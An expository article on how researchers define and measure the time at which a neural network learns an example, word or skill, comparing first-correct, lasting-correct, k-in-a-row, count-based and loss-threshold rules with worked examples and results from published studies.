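# Measuring when a neural network has learned an example or a skill

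## What must be decided before a learning time can be measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training. Researchers often study the order in which a network learns things, such as whether it can label a photograph of a truck before one of a frog, or form plurals before it can name capital cities. They draw conclusions from how well these orders match between networks. To find the order, they need a time at which each thing was learned, but nothing in the network marks that time. Training yields only a series of measurements, which fluctuate and sometimes fall after rising. Researchers must therefore choose a rule for getting a learning time from the measurements, and two sensible rules can give different times.

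### A training run and its records

Training begins with random weights. At each step, the network processes a batch of examples, a formula (the loss) measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Developers of image classifiers tend to count epochs because the network processes the same photographs many times. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its training is usually measured in steps or tokens seen.

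Accuracy is the share of items that a network gets right. Loss is a finer measure. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 15.6 bits. A model can raise the probability of the right token from one in a thousand to one in three, which greatly reduces the loss, without any change in accuracy, because another token can still rank first.

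During training, developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and anyone who has a checkpoint can test the network as it was at that moment. Developers may also repeat the run with another seed, the number that fixes the random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the public collection of Pythia language models to ten seeds at each of five sizes. Each run has 143,000 steps and 154 checkpoints.

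An item is whatever a researcher wants to time, such as an example or a skill. Testing an item at every checkpoint gives its trajectory, and its learning time is when the trajectory first meets a stated criterion. Ranking the items by learning time gives the learning order of that run. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) uses the simplest kind of trajectory, which is 1 when the network classifies an example correctly and 0 when it does not. A change from 0 to 1 is a learning event, and a change from 1 to 0 is a forgetting event. If networks never forgot, the choice of criterion would hardly matter for these trajectories, because each would change at most once, from 0 to 1.

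### Four photographs and two orders

They do forget. Suppose a network is learning to sort photographs into ten classes, and four of the photographs have these (fictitious) records over ten checkpoints:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | First-correct time | Lasting-correct time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
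| Frog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | none |

The first-correct time is the first checkpoint at which the network gets the item right. The lasting-correct time is the checkpoint from which it gets the item right at every later checkpoint. The network learned the cat first, then the frog, then the truck if we use the first-correct time, but in the opposite order if we use the lasting-correct time. Both rules are reasonable, but each has a weakness. The cat's first-correct time may reflect luck, because a blind guess among ten classes is right one time in ten. The lasting-correct time doesn't count any correct answers the network gave on the cat before its last mistake.

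A reversal like this matters because researchers base a good deal of work on learning orders. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained collections of networks on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They scored each photograph by the share of networks that got it right, averaged over the epochs, so photographs learned early score high. The scores from two quite different designs, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement), although AlexNet's final error rate was nearly twice as high.

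This agreement might come from a bias that training gives all networks, or from the structure of the data, which could make some photographs easy for any learner. Hacohen and colleagues tried to separate the two. On a smaller image set, they ran AdaBoost, a method that adds up many simple classifiers, and the order in which it learned the images had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. AdaBoost was also much less accurate, but that does not seem to explain the low correlation, because when they gave it better inputs, its accuracy rose dramatically and the correlation fell to 0.05. So the data alone do not determine the order. Network training alone does not determine it either, because the networks showed no common order on an artificial task with two heavily overlapping clouds of points. Repetition may also affect the order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized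 Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) derives a learning time proportional to difficulty divided by frequency in the data.

Other researchers want to use learning orders for prediction. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, suggest that if skills appear in a stable order, a set of small tests could show whether a new run is ahead of or behind schedule. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, have already used learning times to weight training data. They measured the times in a reference run, then resumed training from the start of a chosen stretch of that run, giving more weight to text whose tokens the run had learned during that stretch. Validation loss fell 11 per cent faster.

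### What "learned" can mean

"Learned" has a third meaning besides the two in the table. We can ask when a network can first do something, when it does it reliably, or when it contains the information it needs to do it.

The first time a model gets an item right, it may have learned nothing about the sentence. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) sampled text from their models after 100 steps and found that 99.8 per cent of the tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. A model in that state gets an item right whenever the correct next word is "the", only because it has learned that "the" is common.

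Reliability is a separate difficulty, because a network can pass a test and later fail it. In the experiments of *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), some runs dropped back below a threshold of 0.95 long after first crossing it. A rule based only on the current value would have grouped those late checkpoints with the ones from before the crossing. The experimenters therefore dated each run by its first crossing, which changed the classification of 47 measurements. This suited their purpose of separating "before" from "after", but the first crossing would be a poor guide to when a run had settled.

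A network can also hold information before its outputs show it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models choose the right verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the answer is "are". In the model with 6.9 billion weights, a probe (a small classifier trained on the internal activations) could tell singular subjects from plural ones almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. The probe and the outputs therefore give different dates for when the model learned subject-verb agreement, and neither is wrong. Conversely, a lucky guess can put the first-correct time before the information exists anywhere in the network.

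### What else the rule has to settle

Researchers must choose what item to time before they choose a criterion for when it has been learned. Hacohen and colleagues timed single photographs. Chang and colleagues timed a million single tokens, each in its own context, where earlier work had averaged over all occurrences of a word. Liu and colleagues timed 91 skills, each with its own set of questions. One skill is naming the capitals of 184 countries, though each capital could also be timed as a separate fact. Another skill has only five questions, so its accuracy can take only six values. Broad items give smoother trajectories, but the smoothness may be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on a single token tends to stay flat, drop within a short stretch and go flat again, while the average over all tokens declines gradually. A word that the model seems to learn slowly may therefore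 be a mixture of contexts that it learned abruptly at different times.

The choice of what to record matters for a similar reason. Recording only whether the answer is correct misses the progress a model makes as the right answer rises from thousandth place to second in the model's ranking. Loss does reflect this progress, but using it requires choosing a threshold below which the example or skill counts as learned.

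The experimenter must also decide whether to test training items or held-out items, on which the network never trains. A network can get a training item right just by memorising it. When Hacohen and colleagues gave photographs random labels, the networks still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set, while held-out accuracy stayed at chance. Every training photograph therefore had a learning time, although there was nothing to learn that would help the networks label the held-out ones. The networks also memorised the randomly labelled photographs in different orders, whereas networks trained on true labels shared a learning order for both training and held-out photographs.

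Even when a network generalises, training items and held-out items can give very different learning times. A long delay between the two is called grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures it as the number of epochs from first reaching 99 per cent accuracy on the training data to first reaching 98 per cent on held-out data, or zero if the held-out data get there first. In language models, such delays occur separately for different groups of data. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) pairs groups of training samples with benchmark questions from the same domain, and finds that accuracy on the questions jumps only after the loss on the paired samples has levelled off. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), which uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, models do better early on with patterns they have met in training, but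 this advantage shrinks as training continues.

### The clock

A learning time also needs a unit. Training steps are the obvious one, but developers choose how many tokens each step contains. Chang and colleagues trained their models on 256 sequences of 128 tokens per step, or about 33,000 tokens. The Pythia models were trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 2.1 million. By step 1,000, Chang and colleagues' models had processed about 33 million tokens and the Pythia models about 2.1 billion, 64 times as many.

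Measuring time in steps, tokens or the logarithm of steps gives the same order of learning within a single run, because all three rise together. Across runs, the choice can change the order of the averages. Suppose one run learns item X at step 1,000 and another learns it at step 100,000, while both learn item Y at step 20,000. The average for X is 50,500 steps, which places it after Y. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to steps gives 10,000 for X, which places it before Y. Both averages are valid, so one has to be chosen. The logarithm treats the move from 1,000 to 2,000 steps as equal to the move from 50,000 to 100,000, which suits training because much happens early.

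A learning time can be given as the loss or accuracy a model had reached, rather than the number of training examples it had seen. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models learned to resume a sequence they had seen before after fewer training examples than smaller models needed, but this ability jumped at a loss of around 0.065 in models of all sizes. The larger models were therefore early when measured by examples but not when measured by loss. Hacohen and colleagues compared different designs at equal accuracy because each design learns at its own pace. Measuring by loss or accuracy preserves the order of learning within a run only as long as the loss keeps falling or the accuracy keeps rising. When runs have no common measure of time, one can compare the order of learning instead of the times, as *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training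 Dynamics* (2026) does for image models measured once an epoch and language models measured every 2.1 billion tokens.

### The spacing of checkpoints

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely a learning time can be measured. An item that fails at one checkpoint and passes at the next was learned somewhere in between, which statisticians call interval censoring, as *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) explains. All items learned between the same two checkpoints get the same learning time. Liu and colleagues had 91 skills and about 20 checkpoints per model, so many ties were unavoidable. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) uses ten checkpoints per model and reports that two changes in Pythia-1B appear together at 6 billion tokens, but warns that more closely spaced checkpoints might separate them.

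Public models differ widely in how often their checkpoints were saved. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo-3-7B released a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens, and those of Apertus-8B about every 210 billion. Everything Apertus-8B learned in its first 210 billion tokens therefore gets the same date. Van der Wal and colleagues note that earlier work had found various internal mechanisms forming in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens. A common remedy is to save more often at the start of training. Chang and colleagues, for example, let the gap between checkpoints grow from 100 steps to 25,000.

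Wide gaps between checkpoints can create ties and, worse, hide differences between the rules and reverse the order of examples. With only checkpoints 5 and 10 of the table above, both rules put the truck and the cat at checkpoint 5 and the frog at 10. The rules agree only because those two checkpoints miss every lapse that made them differ. The frog also now comes after the cat, although its lasting-correct time was earlier than the cat's in the full table.

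### Items that never get there

The ship has no lasting-correct time because it had not met the criterion when measurement ended. It is classed as a never-learned item, but we can't tell from the record whether the network would have learned it by checkpoint 12 or never. Its status also depends on where the record stops. If the run had ended at checkpoint 8, the ship would have tied with the cat.

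The same problem arises when people time computer programs and have to stop the slow ones. *Run2Survive* (2020) describes the two easy responses and objects to both, because filling in a default time distorts the data and dropping the unfinished runs discards information. Researchers who study learning order use versions of each. Liu and colleagues place all never-learned skills together at the end, at 1,001 billion tokens for a run of 1,000 billion. This distorts a ranking only mildly, since these skills do come after all the others, but it treats a skill the model has almost learned the same as one it is nowhere near learning. Wang and colleagues put unlearned tokens in a separate category.

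Some rules return a time for every item, which hides the problem. Chang and colleagues count a token as learned when its fitted loss curve has fallen halfway from chance to its own lowest point. If a token hardly improves, its lowest point is close to chance, and its curve can pass the halfway mark almost immediately. They examined 122 tokens that were among both the earliest learned by this rule and the hardest to predict from the four preceding tokens. Of these, 96 per cent never improved on chance by more than 5 per cent.

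## First correct prediction and lasting correctness

The first-correct time and the lasting-correct time both come from the same record of right and wrong answers. The earliest right answer sets the first-correct time, and the last wrong answer sets the lasting-correct time. Because each time depends on a single answer, one lucky guess or one late error can move an item a long way in the learning order.

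A compromise is to require k correct checkpoints in a row and count the item as learned from the first of them. With k = 3, the four photographs in the table above get the same times as under the lasting-correct rule: 4 for the truck, 6 for the frog, 8 for the cat and none for the ship. With k = 2, the cat stays at 8 but the frog changes to 3, ahead of the truck, which gives a third learning order.

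### Forgetting events

Later authors usually trace these rules to *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, by Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues. For each training example, they recorded the first learning event (the first-correct time) and the number of forgetting events. They called an example unforgettable if the network learned it and never got it wrong again, so its first-correct and lasting-correct times are the same. They ranked examples by the number of forgetting events, treating never-learned examples as forgotten infinitely often. The lasting-correct time is only implicit in their definition of "unforgettable", and others turned it into a score.

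The choice between the two times matters more for some datasets than for others. Toneva and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and found that 91.7 per cent of the digits were unforgettable in all five seeds, so the two times are the same for most of them. The share fell to 75.3 per cent when they shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same way, which makes the task harder for this kind of network. It was 31.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so the two times can differ in at least one run for more than two thirds of those photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs in 100 classes, the share was only 7.6 per cent.

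These shares leave out any lapse that began and ended between two tests of an example. Toneva and colleagues tested each example only when it came up for training, about once an epoch, because testing every example after every update would have taken too much computation.

Two checks tested whether forgetting events were simply noise. In the first, the number of forgetting events per example had an average correlation of 0.89 between seeds, which would be hard to explain if forgetting were random. The second used a copy of the network trained with shuffled updates, which had the same sizes as the real ones but pushed the weights in meaningless directions. That copy forgot each example at most twice. The second check is less convincing because a network trained this way learns little, so it has few opportunities to forget.

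The first-correct time does not predict forgetting very well. Its rank correlation (a measure, from -1 to 1, of how closely two rankings agree) with the number of forgetting events was 0.56. The network first got many examples right within three or four presentations but later forgot them.

### Which answer counts as correct

So far, a right answer has meant one that matches the label in the dataset. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) instead defines an example's "iteration learned" as the training step from which the network's answer always matches its answer at the end of training, whatever the label. This definition suits the paper's comparison of learning times with prediction depth, a measure of how early in its layers a network settles on its final answer.

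Under this rule, an item can count as learned even if the network gets it wrong. A plain fully connected network in the paper finished with 29 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, so about 71 per cent of the test photographs would get a learning time for a wrong answer. The rule also counts every item as learned by the end of training, because it compares the network's answers with its own final answer. It is better understood as a measure of when the answer stopped changing, and it has the advantage of needing no labels.

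The two standards can treat mislabelled items in opposite ways. When Baldock and colleagues randomised 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels, their networks at first classified the mislabelled photographs by their original labels, and learned the assigned labels only later. A network might therefore predict "frog" for a photograph of a frog labelled "truck" until epoch 30, and "truck" from then on. If training continues to epoch 100, both rules date the photograph to epoch 30. If training stops at epoch 20, the network's final prediction is "frog", so Baldock's rule gives the photograph an early learning time, while the rule based on the dataset's label counts it as never learned. The same thing happens with a mislabelled held-out photograph, because the network never trains on the wrong label and so can't memorise it.

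Toneva and colleagues found that the 36 CIFAR-100 examples their network forgot most often were all pictures that appear in the training set under more than one label. One picture of a girl, for example, is also labeled "baby". A network that gives one answer per picture cannot be right about both copies at once, so at most one of them can have a lasting-correct time.

Late learning, as measured by the lasting-correct time, is a poor sign of a labelling error. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) gave 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs a wrong label and measured the lasting-correct time against the given labels. The network learned a large share of the mislabelled photographs at the same time as correctly labelled ones, but it forgot the mislabelled ones sooner. To measure forgetting, Maini and colleagues trained the network on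 half of the data until it got all of it right, then continued training on the other half only. They recorded the epoch after which the network never again got a given photograph from the first half right. If we pick one mislabelled and one correctly labelled photograph at random, this forgetting time identifies the mislabelled one 94 per cent of the time, compared with 58 to 90 per cent for measures taken from the first round of training.

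Toneva and colleagues had seemed to find a clearer signal within a single round. With 20 per cent of labels randomised, no mislabelled photograph was unforgettable, and the mislabelled ones were forgotten most often. The two results are compatible because hard photographs with correct labels are also forgotten, and the lasting-correct time depends only on when a photograph was last forgotten. It ignores how often the photograph was forgotten before then, which is what distinguishes the mislabelled ones.

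### Lucky hits and late errors

Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten classes and has learned nothing about one photograph, so its answer at each checkpoint is an independent guess with a one in ten chance of being right. The photograph then has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting a first-correct time within 20 checkpoints. Requiring two right answers in a row cuts this to 16 per cent, and requiring three cuts it to about 1.6 per cent.

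The right value of k depends on how easy the answer is to guess. A model that guesses at random at each of 20 checkpoints would still get three right answers in a row on 20 per cent of four-option questions. Requiring five in a row lowers that to about 1 per cent.

Luck also affects the lasting-correct time, though less than it affects the time of the first correct prediction. When a network guesses among ten classes, it labels about one photograph in ten correctly at the final checkpoint. Those photographs therefore get a lasting-correct time, usually the final checkpoint itself.

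Late errors distort the measured learning time more. Suppose the network has learned a photograph but still misses it 2 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one miss in the next 100 checkpoints is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 per cent, and each miss resets the lasting-correct time. In a long run, the last miss comes on average about 50 checkpoints before the end. If training continues for 100 checkpoints after the network learned the photograph, the lasting-correct time is almost 60 checkpoints too late on average. If it continues for 1,000, it is about 950 too late. The three-in-a-row rule does not have this problem, because the network has a 94 per cent chance of getting the photograph right at the first three checkpoints after learning it, however long the run.

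These errors can hide real differences in learning time. Suppose a network learns one photograph at checkpoint 51 and another at checkpoint 61. It guesses on each photograph until it learns it, then gets it wrong 2 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each rule would order the two correctly in a run of 150 checkpoints. In the last row, the photograph that the network got right at more checkpoints is taken to be the one it learned earlier.

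| Rule | True order | Tie | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-correct time | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| Three correct in a row | 96% | under 1% | 4% |
| Lasting-correct time | 51% | 1% | 48% |
| Number of correct checkpoints | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

The first-correct and lasting-correct times do no better than a coin toss here, although the network learned the photographs ten checkpoints apart.

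### Where the independence assumption fails

The calculations assume that each answer is independent of the one before, which is not true of real networks. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and tend to give the same answers. Early in training, a classifier may answer "frog" to almost everything, and while it does, it gets every frog right. Requiring three correct answers in a row doesn't exclude these cases if the phase lasts for three checkpoints. The earliest checkpoints of Chang and colleagues' language models would likewise pass this test wherever the correct next word is "the".

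Misses are also spread unevenly over items. If every photograph had a miss rate of 2 per cent, each would have less than a 2 per cent chance of going 200 presentations without a miss, and would almost never do so in all five of five runs. Yet 31.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs had no misses in five runs of about that length. Some photographs must therefore have a miss rate far below 2 per cent, which makes their lasting-correct times trustworthy, while others have a much higher one. Toneva and colleagues also found that the photographs their network forgot most often were ones it missed by a wide margin, so these misses were not close calls.

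The miss rate also changes during training, partly because developers change the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, plotted training accuracy on CIFAR-10 for groups of photographs ranging from typical to unusual. Accuracy jumped both times they lowered the learning rate, and it jumped most for the unusual photographs. Lasting-correct times probably cluster just after such drops in the learning rate, and so partly reflect the developer's schedule. If the learning rate falls to nearly zero by the end of training, the answers stop changing and late errors become rarer than the calculation above suggests.

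Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight checkpoints while fine-tuning language models on mathematics problems. They compared the share of test questions that a model got right at any checkpoint with the share it got right at the last one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, one version of Qwen2.5-7B got 81.4 per cent of questions right at one or more checkpoints but only 25.3 per cent right at the last. Li and colleagues describe the difference of 56.1 points as forgetting. But a model that guessed at random would get 90 per cent of the questions right at least once in eight tries and 25 per cent right at the last checkpoint, so most of the apparent forgetting on this test could be luck.

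In the same experiment, another version of the model, trained by reinforcement learning, answered 33.8 per cent of these questions correctly at the end of training and 74.7 per cent correctly at one or more checkpoints. If it had learned some answers and guessed the rest independently at each checkpoint, the second figure would have been about 91 per cent. It seems to have repeated many of its wrong guesses from one checkpoint to the next.

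Lucky guesses do not explain all of Li and colleagues' results. OlympiadBench consists of mathematics problems whose answers are hard to guess, yet the first version solved 55.8 per cent of the problems at some point in training and only 40.1 per cent at the end. Random sampling did not cause these changes either, because the models always chose the most likely next token. For about one problem in six, the first-correct time therefore marks a real success that was lost by the end of training.

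One way to deal with luck is to estimate its effect and subtract it. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models before and after a stage of further training. They assume that a model either knows the answer to a question or picks one of its k options at random. If accuracy is a, the share of lucky right answers is (1 − a)/(k − 1). They multiply this share by the error rate after training to estimate the share of questions that would go from right to wrong by chance, and subtract that from the share that actually did.

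This correction is probably too small when the model's knowledge has changed little. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions is 40 per cent both before and after, and the model has learned the answers to the same 20 per cent of questions each time. It gets another 20 per cent right by chance. The formula puts chance forgetting at 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent of all questions, where 0.6 is the error rate over all questions, including those whose answers the model has learned. But the model will miss three quarters of the questions it first got right by chance, which is 15 per cent of all questions.

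Testing the same fact with several questions adds another source of luck to measurements of when a model learned it. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what language models learn from their training data, counts a fact as learned if the model correctly answers at least one question that links the subject to the answer. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of getting each answer right by luck, independently of the others, a fact with one question has a 5 per cent chance of counting as learned, while a fact with ten questions has a 40 per cent chance. The LMEnt models both gained and lost facts in every stretch of 20,000 steps, and this lenient criterion may explain some of those changes.

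*From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which follows facts through training on Wikipedia text, points out that a model may learn enough from related facts to make an educated guess. It concludes that there may be no clear yes-or-no definition of having learned a fact. Requiring correct answers at several checkpoints in a row would not rule out educated guesses, since they can be right every time.

### Counting correct answers instead of choosing a moment

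The count of correct checkpoints did best in the table above because it uses the whole trajectory, so one lucky prediction or late error changes it by only one. Jiang and colleagues preferred it to the first-correct time because networks can forget what they have learned. They counted the epochs in which the network classified each training example correctly and called this count the cumulative binary training loss. Unlike an ordinary loss, it is high when the network learned the example early and reliably.

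They wanted a substitute that needed less computation than their consistency score, which measures how well an example fits the patterns in the rest of the data. To compute the score, they trained networks on random subsets containing from 10 to 90 per cent of the training set, and recorded how often networks classified an example correctly when it was not in their subset. A typical photograph of a truck scores high, because a network can learn to recognise it from photographs of other trucks. A mislabelled or very unusual photograph scores low. The method required training 2,000 networks for each subset size, or 18,000 for nine sizes, while the count requires training only one.

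On CIFAR-10, the count from a single run had a rank correlation of 0.864 with the consistency score. The network's confidence in the right answer at a single epoch had a correlation below 0.8, which varied with the epoch. A measure based on how close an example's internal representation was to those of other examples reached about 0.7. The high correlation for the count doesn't follow from the definitions, because the count describes examples the network trained on and the consistency score describes examples it did not. The correlation suggests that networks learn an example early when many others support it.

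However, the number of correct checkpoints doesn't show when the network learned an example. Over 100 epochs, a photograph that the network gets right only in the first 50 has the same count as one it gets right only in the last 50. In the table of four photographs, the truck and the frog each have seven correct checkpoints, although the network lapsed only on the frog. The ship has a count of 2 even though it has no lasting-correct time. This lets it be ranked with the other photographs, but hides the fact that the network had not learned it by the end of training.

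Several recent papers use scores like these to estimate memorisation. The usual measure of memorisation is the chance that a network gets an example right when the example is in its training set, minus the chance when it is not. Calculating this directly takes a lot of compute, because it requires retraining the network without each example. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses the lasting-correct time as a substitute, after a check on 150 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 photographs found moderate to high correlations with the usual measure. This substitute has the same weakness to late errors described above.

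Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, summed each example's loss over training instead of recording whether each prediction was right or wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the average over epochs, which gives the same ranking. Unlike a count, this score separates a near miss from a confident mistake. Ravikumar and colleagues report that it has a high cosine similarity with the usual measure of memorisation, but this is weaker evidence than a high rank correlation would be, because even unrelated lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity. For two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75.

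*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* adds up the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the input. It starts from the observation that networks learn less memorised examples earlier, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that networks learn typical examples earlier.

### Learning orders across 142 training set-ups

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021) used the lasting-correct time, which they call the "learned iteration", in one of the largest comparisons of learning orders. An example that is never learned in a run of T epochs gets T + 1. They then add each example's average loss over the run to its learned iteration. This breaks the many ties between examples learned in the same epoch, but it can also reverse the order of examples learned in nearby epochs, because the average loss can be greater than 1. For instance, an example learned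 at epoch 10 with an average loss of 2.5 scores 12.5, so it comes after one learned at epoch 12 with an average loss of 0.3, which scores 12.3.

They measured these times on CIFAR-10 for 142 combinations of network design and training method. Convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image, learned the photographs in similar orders, and the orders were even more similar among closely related designs. They were much less similar to the orders for fully connected networks, which lack this built-in search. So an example's place in the order depends partly on the kind of network, although it is fairly stable within one kind.

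The lasting-correct time can be noisy, but random late errors can't explain this much agreement, because they would make the orders disagree. Wu and colleagues also trained in ways that kept such errors down. In many of the runs, the learning rate fell smoothly towards zero, which limits late changes. To compare two designs more closely, they averaged the times over five seeds and tested the network on the photographs without the random flips used in training. Under these conditions, the learned iteration agreed well with the consistency score and with the loss at epoch 10. The loss at a single late epoch was less reliable. After 180 epochs, one network's loss no longer correlated with the other scores. Wu and colleagues suspect this was because the network had memorised the training set and had almost no loss left on any photograph.

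Wu and colleagues then tested whether they could change the order by choosing what the network trained on first. They started with a fifth of the photographs and added the rest later. The learning order stayed close to the usual one when they began with the easiest photographs or, to a lesser extent, with a random selection. When they began with the hardest, the network learned more of the difficult photographs early, and the order agreed much less with the other orders. The shared order they had found across convolutional networks therefore holds when every photograph is available from the start of training.

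## Loss thresholds and fitted learning curves

Researchers who measure when a language model learns a word often track surprisal, another name for the loss on a single token. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) uses surprisal, in bits, to measure how unexpected a word is under the model's probabilities. To follow a word across many contexts, researchers average its surprisal over sentences that contain it.

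Surprisal has no natural point at which a word becomes "learned", so researchers have to choose one. The simplest choice is a fixed threshold, such as 8 bits for every word. Another is a relative threshold, such as halfway between chance and the lowest surprisal the model reaches on that word. A third option is to fit an S-shaped curve to the measurements and use its midpoint.

### One level for all words or one for each

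Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 30,000 words, so chance-level surprisal is log2(30,000), or 14.9 bits. The table gives invented surprisals for "ago", which is easy to predict after "two years", and "purple", which is hard to predict almost anywhere.

| Training step | "ago" (bits) | "purple" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| 300 | 13.0 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| 3,000 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
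| 10,000 | 4.5 | 10.4 |
| 30,000 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The halfway level is 8.4 bits (a probability of about 1 in 340) for "ago", whose floor is 2 bits, and 12.4 bits (about 1 in 5,400) for "purple", whose floor is 10 bits. Because "purple" needs a much lower probability to count as learned, the halfway rule puts it at step 1,000 and "ago" at step 3,000, although the model predicts "ago" better at every checkpoint.

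A fixed threshold can't reverse the order of two words in this way, because the lower of two curves always reaches a given level first. With a threshold of 12 bits, the model learns "ago" at step 1,000 and "purple" at step 3,000. But a low threshold excludes some words. At 8 bits, "purple" never counts as learned, although 10 bits may be the best any model could do, since the words before a colour rarely indicate which colour it will be. This is the main argument for judging each word by its own floor.

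The floor depends on the model and the length of training as well as on the word. If we interpolate between the checkpoints in the table, the halfway rule puts the learning time for "ago" at about step 600 when training stops at step 3,000, step 1,600 when it stops at 10,000, and step 2,900 when it stops at 30,000. Longer training lowers the floor and therefore the threshold, so the learning time moves later even though the early part of the curve is identical in all three cases. Similarly, a larger model that reaches a lower floor must reach a lower loss before the word counts as learned.

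### The ages at which models acquire words

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, applied the halfway rule to words that children learn early. From a 651-word checklist on which parents mark what their child can say, they kept the 611 words that were single tokens for their models. They trained two LSTMs, which process text one token at a time, and two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, which can draw on many tokens at once. In each pair, one model predicted a word from the text before it, and the other used the text on both sides.

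Each model trained for a million steps. At about 200 of these steps, Chang and Bergen averaged each word's surprisal over up to 512 occurrences in held-out text. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's averages, with training steps on a logarithmic scale, and defined the word's age of acquisition as the point where the curve crossed the halfway level.

The term "age of acquisition" and the 50 per cent figure come from research on children, where a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children say it. The analogy is loose because the figure for children is a share of a population, whereas for a model it marks the point in training halfway down the model's surprisal curve. The model may still give the right word a probability well below 1 per cent at that point.

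The reversal in the table does not seem to have dominated Chang and Bergen's results. Words with a higher floor tended to have a later age of acquisition, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. Much of this came from word frequency, which affects both quantities, and adjusting for it lowered the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.46. They were still positive, even though the rule gives badly predicted words an easier threshold. The risk of a reversal is greater for single tokens, some of which hardly improve at all, as Chang and colleagues' set of 122 tokens shows.

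Chang and Bergen also tried thresholds other than halfway, in steps of 10 per cent. Nearly every effect kept the same direction. For example, models still learned longer words earlier, whereas children learn them later. This supports their conclusions about groups of words, but individual words could still have changed places in the learning order.

### The centre of an S-curve

Chang and Bergen used the fitted curve only to smooth the measurements. Wang and colleagues instead take the learning time directly from the curve's centre. For a single token in its context, they model the loss at point a in training as

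loss(a) ≈ post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here "post" is the level at which the loss settles after the drop, and Δ is the size of the drop, so the loss starts near post + Δ. The learning time, τ, is the step at which the loss is halfway between the two levels. λ sets how sharp the drop is, and the middle 80 per cent of the drop takes about 4.4/λ steps. For example, if a token's loss falls from 10 bits to 2 with τ = 20,000 and λ = 0.001, the loss is 6 bits at step 20,000. It falls from 9.2 bits to 2.8 between about steps 17,800 and 22,200.

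Wang and colleagues ran more than 110 training runs in three designs. In the first, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of mixed text and fitted a curve to each validation token's loss over training. The second used 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model, on between 1 and 35 billion tokens. The third used 60 runs of models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. Only the first design gives a learning time in the usual sense. In the other two, τ is the point at which the loss drops across separate runs, measured in amount of data for the second design and computation per token for the third.

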